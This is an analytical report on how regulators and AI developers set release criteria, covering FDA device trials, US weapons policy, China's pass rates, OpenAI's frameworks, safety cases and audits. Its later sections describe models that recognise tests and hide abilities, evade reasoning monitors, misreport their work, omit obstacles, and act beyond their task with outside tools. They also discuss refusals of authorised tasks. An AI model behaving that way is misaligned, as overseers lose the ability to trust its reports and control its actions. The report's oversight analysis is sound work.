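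The FDA reviewed IDx-DR through its De Novo process in 2018. The software detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first device in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

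The company, IDx, recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten ordinary clinics. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients. Expert readers used these images to judge who had the disease, without seeing the software's results. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

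The trial had targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the device detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly identifies as not having it). It produced complete results for 819 patients.

| | Value to rule out | Target | Result | Lower bound, at 97.5 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75 per cent | 85 per cent | 173 of 198 (87.4 per cent) | 81.1 per cent |
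| Specificity | 77.5 per cent | 82.5 per cent | 556 of 621 (89.5 per cent) | 86.5 per cent |

The trial succeeded statistically if it ruled out the values in the first column. The planners used the targets in the second column to calculate how many patients they needed. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, calls those targets "performance thresholds".

A "target of 85 per cent" can mean either the result that a device has to reach in its trial or the performance that the trial has to prove, and a standard should specify which. In the IDx-DR trial, which had 198 patients with the disease, 161 correct results (81 per cent) would have been enough to rule out a sensitivity of 75 per cent. The device's result exceeded the 85 per cent target, but the lower confidence bound was 81.1 per cent, so the trial did not prove a sensitivity above 85 per cent. Proving that at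 the same observed rate would have taken about 750 patients with the disease.

Missing results also affected the margin, because the expert readers could not complete a grading for 40 patients. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7 per cent. That is below the target, but still high enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75 per cent.

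### What the device's accuracy means in a clinic

Partway through the trial, IDx began seeking out patients with high blood sugar so that it would have enough cases of the disease. About 19 per cent of the patients recruited without this targeting had it. In 1,000 patients like them, IDx-DR would find about 170 of the 194 cases, miss 24 and send 84 people without the disease to a specialist. The missed cases would mostly be milder ones. In the trial, the device detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form.

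A device that misses one case in eight may still be better than the care patients already get. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 per cent, measured against the same kind of reference standard. A pass mark of 95 per cent might have kept the device off the market and left more cases undetected.

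The trial also shows why the test conditions belong in the criterion. An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory collection of images, about ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and partly to a stricter reference standard, since the expert readers in the new trial saw more of the retina than the software did.

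IDx also checked whether results depended on the camera or the person using it. According to Innolitics, results agreed 99.6 per cent of the time across 240 sets of images. The sets came from only 24 people, so they were far from independent.

### Later versions and rival devices

The FDA's rules for this kind of device require a company to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, test the device under realistic conditions, and measure how much results vary with the user and the camera. The rules set no minimum accuracy, so the 85 per cent target did not apply to IDx-DR's competitors.

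A rival device, AEYE-DS, reached the market in November 2022. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists its targets as sensitivity above 82 per cent and specificity above 87 per cent. The sensitivity target was lower than IDx-DR's, which allowed more missed cases, and the specificity target was higher, which allowed fewer false alarms. The device exceeded both, with 93 per cent sensitivity and 91 per cent specificity. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), its makers describe three trials with more than 1,200 patients.

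The FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR in June 2022 by comparing it with version 2.0. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports a sensitivity of 87.7 per cent and a specificity of 90.1 per cent, based on data from the original trial. Using the same patients makes the two versions easy to compare, but it provides no evidence about patients the company hadn't already studied. A developer who knows which cases an old version missed could also tune the new version to them.

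Comparing a new device with an earlier one can also lower standards over time. If a regulator accepted each new version as equivalent despite a drop of two percentage points in sensitivity, a device that started at 87 per cent sensitivity could fall to 77 per cent after five new versions. Comparing every version with the original target as well would prevent this.

### Approving changes in advance

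A predetermined change control plan lets a company get approval for updates before it makes them. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. IDx-DR already had a similar plan in 2018, a protocol specifying which software changes would need a new FDA submission.

The plan has three parts. The company first describes the changes it intends to make, such as adapting the software to a new camera. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the performance the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If an update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without another submission. A change to the device's intended use generally falls outside the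 plan.

Approving a test once and repeating it for each update is one of the better ways to deal with frequent model updates. A regulator could approve the grid agent's 3,000-run stop test, for example, and the supplier could repeat it every month. But under the device rules, the company runs the later tests itself and decides whether the device has passed. The FDA can inspect the records afterwards, but patients may already be using the new version. An independent laboratory could run the tests instead without slowing most updates much.

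### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies to weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and to some less autonomous ones. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack.

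An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the US military puts it into service. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

Before the weapon enters service, the officials must verify that tests have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to deceive it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or prompt the operator for further instructions. Operators need clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Developers must also show that they can reprogram the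 weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

These requirements cover controllability, security and predictability, but none sets a numerical limit. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Evaluators could count such engagements in a test, but the directive only requires developers to reduce their probability and consequences to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

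The Department of Defense evidently expected to develop firmer limits, since the directive assigns the under secretary for research to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". If the threshold were one unintended engagement in 1,000 encounters, testers would need 3,000 encounters with no unintended engagement to show that a weapon met it. A test range could hardly stage that many with live weapons, so testers would have to simulate most of them, and the result would depend on how well the simulation imitated an enemy's decoys and jamming.

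The directive's rule on updates is more concrete. After the first operational tests, developers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also look for new operating states and test each one they find. Developers may never identify all the states of a deep-learning system, so this rule suits conventional software better. A modified weapon needs fresh approval from the senior officials only if its algorithms, targets or conditions of use "substantially differ" from what they approved, and the directive doesn't define "substantially".

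Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, which often arrive too fast for people to react. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

The Arms Control Association, a US organisation that promotes limits on weapons, criticised the 2023 text for again leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. US officials have defended the flexible wording by saying that the right level differs between weapons, such as a missile defence system and a drone that hunts for vehicles. That is a good reason not to use one rule for all weapons, but the department could still set a level for each type.

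### Changes to weapons policy in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The order also requires their AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons, as Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports. That policy, a 2023 directive, was still in force when the article appeared in late June.

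Military doctrine is moving towards greater autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers revised targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The guidance describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also says there are serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

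The policy update also has to settle what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions need updating because people can't agree on what the term means. The definition will affect more systems if the Pentagon sets up its planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders were pressing ahead in December.

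### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the talks broke down.

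That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be important for national defence, but that current frontier models are not reliable enough to control them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability.

Published tests of consistency, resistance to attack and stated confidence give this view some support. But those tests involved work such as coding and customer service, so they don't measure how often a model would misidentify a target. A weapon's designers could also limit the model to a narrow task and use conventional software to prevent the weapon from attacking outside an approved area.

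The Pentagon held that the law and its own policies already govern the use of force, and that a supplier should not add further limits. A commander also needs to know that a model will work when needed. If it refuses a lawful order during an attack, people could die, just as they could from a wrong answer.

The appeals court in Washington accepted a version of this argument by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. The judges held that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt the company's good intentions.

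Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unlawful, concluding that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. That ruling was still in force in late September, and Anthropic was considering a further challenge to the Washington decision.

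Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about different kinds of reliability. Anthropic worried about how often the model would make a mistake, while the Pentagon worried that the supplier might stop the model from doing a permitted job. Evaluators could address both concerns by measuring how often the model misidentifies targets in realistic conditions and how often it refuses authorised tasks. They would have to repeat the tests after every update, and the military would need control over when an update took effect. Someone would still have to decide how many errors and refusals are acceptable, and Directive 3000.09 leaves that decision to the officials who approve the weapon.

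### High-impact AI in US civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum defines an AI system as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect, including effects on people's rights, safety, access to public services or critical infrastructure. National security systems are exempt.

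Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects its real use.
2. Assess its expected benefits, data, costs and effects on people, including an independent review within the agency.
3. Monitor its performance and any harm.
4. Train the people who use it.
5. Provide human oversight and a fail-safe where appropriate.
6. Give people affected by a decision a way to appeal.
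7. Ask users and the public for feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Small pilot projects can also be exempt.

M-25-21 doesn't specify an error rate or a number of test cases. Two veterans' hospitals could test the same model for detecting sepsis, one requiring it to find 80 per cent of cases and the other only 40 per cent, and both could comply. If a supplier won't share its model or data, an agency can test the system by sending it queries and checking the answers, which is enough to measure a failure rate.

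The way agencies report their use of AI makes their test results hard to compare. They have to be ready to show OMB their documentation, but most of what the public sees is an annual inventory of AI uses and summaries of any waivers. The inventory records whether an agency has tested a system, but not how often the system was wrong. If OMB added the metric, the number of test cases and the result to each entry, two agencies that use the same product could at least compare their results.

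Australia's technical standard for government AI is more detailed, with 148 criteria covering a system from design to shutdown. It requires tests of controllability and functional tests against metrics defined beforehand. It also requires "calibration testing", but elsewhere it uses "calibration" to mean adjusting a system at deployment. It requires a search for known vulnerabilities but only recommends having people attack the system to find new ones. Each agency chooses the metrics and pass marks for its own system.

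### China's numerical pass rates

China has regulated generative AI services for the public since August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch.

In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published technical document TC260-003, which turned this assessment into a series of tests. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 replaced it on 1 November 2025 and kept its approach and main figures. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but the tests support registration, so a provider that ignored them would struggle to launch.

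| What the assessor checks | Minimum test size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not fixed | At most 5 per cent illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of the data | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
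| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At most 5 per cent refused |

The 2,000 questions must cover 31 risks. Eight concern content that the authorities consider contrary to "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others include breaches of commercial rules, violations of privacy and inaccurate answers.

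The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. The questions in that bank cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, which a cautious provider might otherwise block entirely. The Chinese rules were ahead of many Western safety tests in this respect, because those tests measured only harmful answers.

Few other AI standards specify the quantity to measure, the sample and the pass mark together. China could do so partly because the services all produce text or other content that an assessor can sample and judge, whereas the EU's standards have to cover recruitment software as well as power grids. The Chinese government also claims the authority to decide which content is acceptable, so the committee didn't have to leave that decision to providers. And a pass mark gives the yes or no answer that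 registration requires.

### What China's tests measure

The tests mostly measure content, such as how often a chatbot produces forbidden political statements, so the grid agent could pass every test in the table and still open the wrong breaker. The tests also don't measure whether an operator can stop an agent or whether a thief can copy its weights.

Accuracy counts for little in the overall score. Two of the 31 risks concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in specialised services, such as medical information and critical infrastructure. The question bank needs at least 20 questions on each, or 40 out of 2,000. A model that got all 40 wrong and everything else right would score about 98 per cent. The more political risks need at least 50 questions each. If the bank held only that minimum, a model could fail every question on three of these risks, get the rest right and still expect to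 score 92.5 per cent. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

The rules also apply the pass marks to the observed score and require no confidence level. A model that gives acceptable answers 89 per cent of the time has about a one-in-six chance of scoring at least 90 per cent on 1,000 questions. The provider can run the assessment itself or hire another organisation to do it. The provider also builds the question banks, so it may train the model on similar questions. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials also question models themselves, which makes such training less useful.

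The check on training data gives a precise estimate of how much of the data is unacceptable. If the true share is 4 per cent, a random sample of 4,000 items will usually give a figure between 3.4 and 4.6 per cent, however large the whole collection is. But the check offers almost no protection against data poisoning, which can take as few as 250 documents. If someone planted 250 documents among a billion, a sample of 4,000 would include one of them only about once in 1,000 checks.

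The method could still work for other properties. A power grid regulator could replace the question bank with a bank of switching plans, and count safe orders instead of acceptable answers. It would need a much stricter pass mark than 90 per cent, and therefore a much larger test.

### The four questions

All these regimes require some evidence before use, but only the FDA's reviews and the Chinese standards attach numbers to it.

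| | Defined quantity? | Test procedure? | Pass mark? | Obligation before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review of IDx-DR | Yes: sensitivity and specificity | Yes: a clinical trial | 85 and 82.5 per cent, for this device only | Yes |
| FDA change control plans | Yes: the company proposes it in the plan | Yes: the company follows the approved protocol | Set in the plan | Yes, before each update that the plan covers |
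| Directive 3000.09 | Partly: unintended engagements, but no rate | Partly: realistic tests, with the method left open | None; senior officials judge | Yes, with exemptions and waivers |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | The agency chooses it | Partly: testing is compulsory, but the method is open | The agency sets it | Yes for high-impact AI, with waivers |
| Australia's technical standard | The agency chooses it | Partly: it lists the kinds of test | The agency sets it | The standard marks many of its tests as required |
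| TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes: shares of acceptable content and refusals | Yes: random samples of data and questions | Yes: for example, 90 per cent acceptable answers | In practice, for public services that must register |

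## Release criteria for general-purpose models

IDx-DR could have a sensitivity target because it does one job for one kind of patient. But a hospital may use a general-purpose AI model to summarise patient records, while a power company uses the same model to plan switching and an army uses it to sort intelligence reports. Each organisation can tolerate different errors, and the developer has to decide whether to release the model before knowing most of its uses.

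The same error rate also produces more errors when a model has more users. Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong answer once in 100,000 requests. A hospital that sends it 200 requests a day would get one such answer about every 16 months. If the developer's service handles a billion requests a day, it would give 10,000 a day.

The developer also can't test safeguards that its customers will add later, such as the grid company's interlocks. Release criteria therefore mostly cover harms that could arise whatever the customer does, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or an agent that escapes its operator's control. They leave ordinary mistakes to whoever builds the model into a larger system. This division of work is reasonable, but it makes a developer's decision to release a model weak evidence that the model can safely operate circuit breakers.

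A developer can base the decision on capability thresholds, numerical risk thresholds or a safety case, or combine them.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels that require safeguards, High and Critical. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Models with High capability need safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

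In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, its highest threshold, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it with stronger safeguards two days after the designation, so reaching the highest threshold doesn't by itself prevent a release.

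The threshold determines when a model needs safeguards, but not when the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Different leaders could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

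OpenAI can also change its thresholds. In August 2026, it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed those thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was also tightening several safeguards, so the rewrite isn't evidence of weaker standards. But The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

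Capability thresholds also miss some kinds of bad behaviour. In the 2025 version, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards only as subjects for research. A model that often exceeded its task or misreported its work could therefore stay below every threshold.

There are good reasons to use capability thresholds as a trigger for closer examination. Developers can measure what a model can do before they release it, whereas the chance that someone will misuse it depends on people they have never met. A threshold can also give a developer time to build safeguards before a dangerous ability is widespread. The developer still needs a separate test of the safeguards.

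Measurement is becoming harder. In a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its previous released flagship, GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test and hides an ability can appear to be below a threshold it has crossed.

### Numerical risk thresholds

Aviation regulators start with the highest probability of catastrophe they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes a similar approach for AI. The study comes from SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk.

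The developer first states the probability and severity of harm it will tolerate. It then chooses one measurable indicator of the danger and another of how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches a set level on the danger indicator, the safeguards must reach a matching level on theirs. If they can't, the developer pauses development or deployment.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its model enables an attack that blacks out a region. It expects 50 capable attackers a year to try, and estimates from tests that each would succeed 2 per cent of the time with the model's full help. Without safeguards, about one attack a year would succeed. To meet the limit, the safeguards must therefore fail against no more than one attacker in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer can show this only with 30,000 independent test attacks on the safeguards, all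 unsuccessful, by people as skilled as the real attackers.

The figures of 50 attackers and 2 per cent are guesses. If there were 500 attackers, the safeguards would have to be ten times as good. Aviation regulators could derive their target from decades of accident records, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. A precise threshold could therefore give a false impression of certainty.

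Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders have no figure to examine. If the developer publishes its limit and calculations, critics can dispute the assumed number of attackers, and anyone can see whether the developer later relaxes the limit. This is a convincing reason to publish the estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate enough to decide a release on its own. Developers would do better to start with the parts they can test, such as how often a safeguard fails.

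### Safety cases

A safety case, which the UN's new rules for driverless vehicles require, can combine test results with other evidence. For advanced AI models, Stelling and colleagues list three common types of argument. The developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if the model had that ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt a harmful action.

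A current project at OpenAI shows what the parts of such an argument look like. Apollo Research is assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims it will examine:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
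3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Some of these claims protect against errors in others. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the model has no tendency to subvert its developers and 90 per cent sure that monitors would detect an attempt, the chance that both claims are wrong is 1 per cent only if they fail independently. They may not, because a model that recognises tests might behave well in them and also leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, so the fourth claim needs new evidence for each model.

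A safety case also has no built-in pass mark. The developer writes the argument and may be inclined to find its own evidence persuasive. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of AI capability can bring complex behaviour that earlier evidence didn't cover.

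The format still has an advantage over a list of test scores because it requires the developer to state what each result is supposed to prove. Critics outside the company can then challenge the weakest claim directly, provided they have enough access. A regulator could also set limits for individual claims, such as a minimum share of planted misbehaviour that monitors must detect.

### What binds developers now

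The EU AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage systemic risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks.

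Under the code, a company defines measurable tiers of risk, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and adds a safety margin. It may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, but two companies could choose different tiers and both comply. Each company must also state which attackers it intends to protect the model against. The code sets no maximum rate of successful attacks, no time limit for stopping an agent and no minimum level of calibration.

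California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, including when they use models internally, and must report serious safety incidents. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers face a fine of up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, but it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A framework adds to this uncertainty if it says only that risks must be "sufficiently" small.

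SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These figures set a minimum severity for the harm but no limit on its probability. They also exclude many high-stakes failures, such as a blackout that killed or seriously injured 40 patients and caused $900 million of damage.

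New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, which requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Neither state sets a common maximum failure rate for models. Illinois has also adopted a law on frontier AI.

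In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The company still bases its definitions of the most serious risks on its own Preparedness Framework, so the laws give legal weight to a company's framework more than they replace it.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its reported terms include no performance level, so a company could keep all three promises and still release a model that obeys only 95 per cent of stop commands. The accord has nevertheless affected at least one signatory, OpenAI, which links its new programme of outside assessments to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

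### How company frameworks score

These laws rely on companies' own frameworks, so it matters how much the companies promise in them. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework and their reasons.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies for each criterion would score 51 per cent.

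| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who makes decisions | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Reducing risks | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Identifying risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 per cent | 28 per cent |

The last row is the most important for release criteria because it covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures that risk. A company could greatly improve its governance by copying its competitors, but no company has good risk limits to copy. Every framework scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

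Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" actions such as pausing development, but it was unclear who could order them. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

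The grades measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a detailed document could score higher than a careful one with a vague document. But a vague framework is still a problem when the law requires an authority to check whether the company has followed it. The criteria come from earlier work at SaferAI, and other experts might choose different weights. Comparing a young industry with nuclear power is also demanding. Some of the frameworks have changed since the study, so the scores shouldn't be read as current ratings.

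### Independent auditing

An independent auditor could check whether a company does what its framework promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditors would check the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

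Audits would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it. For example, the July attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
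|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | More reliance on information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust and wider coverage of the company | Not yet feasible |
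| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels measure confidence in the audit, unlike safety integrity levels, which measure how rarely a safety function fails. An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a model is unsafe, so a buyer would be wrong to read "AAL-2" on a product as a safety rating.

The proposal deals sensibly with model updates. An audit report would state the conditions under which its findings hold and would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. Automated checks would monitor for changes between full audits. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a body to supervise the auditors, restrictions on staff moving between audit firms and AI companies, and ways to reduce auditors' financial dependence on the companies they examine.

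Auditing can't make up for the lack of a pass mark. If a company promises to reduce a risk "sufficiently", an auditor can check that its leaders discussed the question but has no agreed figure to compare the result with. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics and criteria. This would be better than leaving them to the company, but one auditor could then pass a model that another fails. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that already assess AI companies and could gain from a growing market, although their expertise is one reason to take the proposal seriously.

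OpenAI's first embedded assessments show how difficult access can be for outside assessors. On 16 November 2026, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Depending on the assessment, the assessors can access unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems.

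In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

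Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal limits its conclusions. These terms allow a critical report but leave OpenAI with some control over the evidence, which the highest assurance levels are meant to avoid.

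### OpenAI's staged reviews and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes in unusual detail how a developer decides whether a model may proceed. OpenAI divides the process into research, use by its own employees, and release to customers, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave during research, so it relies heavily on isolating and monitoring the model at that stage. It no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation. As a model gains access to real systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software. At each stage, reviewers judge whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

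One published shutdown time could be used directly in a measurable release criterion. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, reports that a central "Control Room" can stop further model output from research work within 35 seconds of a stop command, without each project needing its own shutdown mechanism. If 700 agents each acted once every ten seconds, they would take about 2,450 more actions in that time. An outside laboratory could test how often the system meets the 35-second limit. It would also need to measure how long OpenAI takes to notice the problem and check whether actions that agents have already scheduled still go ahead.

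OpenAI had already applied its release criteria to GPT-6.1 Astra in September, when it cancelled the model's planned release. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. She said it was less honest with users about what it had done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

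The decision is good evidence that a developer can hold back a commercially important model because of its behaviour. It also shows why capability thresholds aren't enough, since the stated reasons were that the model was deceptive and went beyond its task. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity.

But the published reasons don't set a pass mark. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. These problems may have been much smaller than those of GPT-6.1 Astra, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell what level of dishonesty OpenAI considered too high in September or what level it accepted in November.

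A comparison with the previous model also needs enough test runs. Suppose the old model misreports its work in 2 per cent of runs and the new one in 3 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this 50 per cent increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer would need about 3,800 runs of each model. Small declines could also add up over several versions, as with the FDA's device comparisons.

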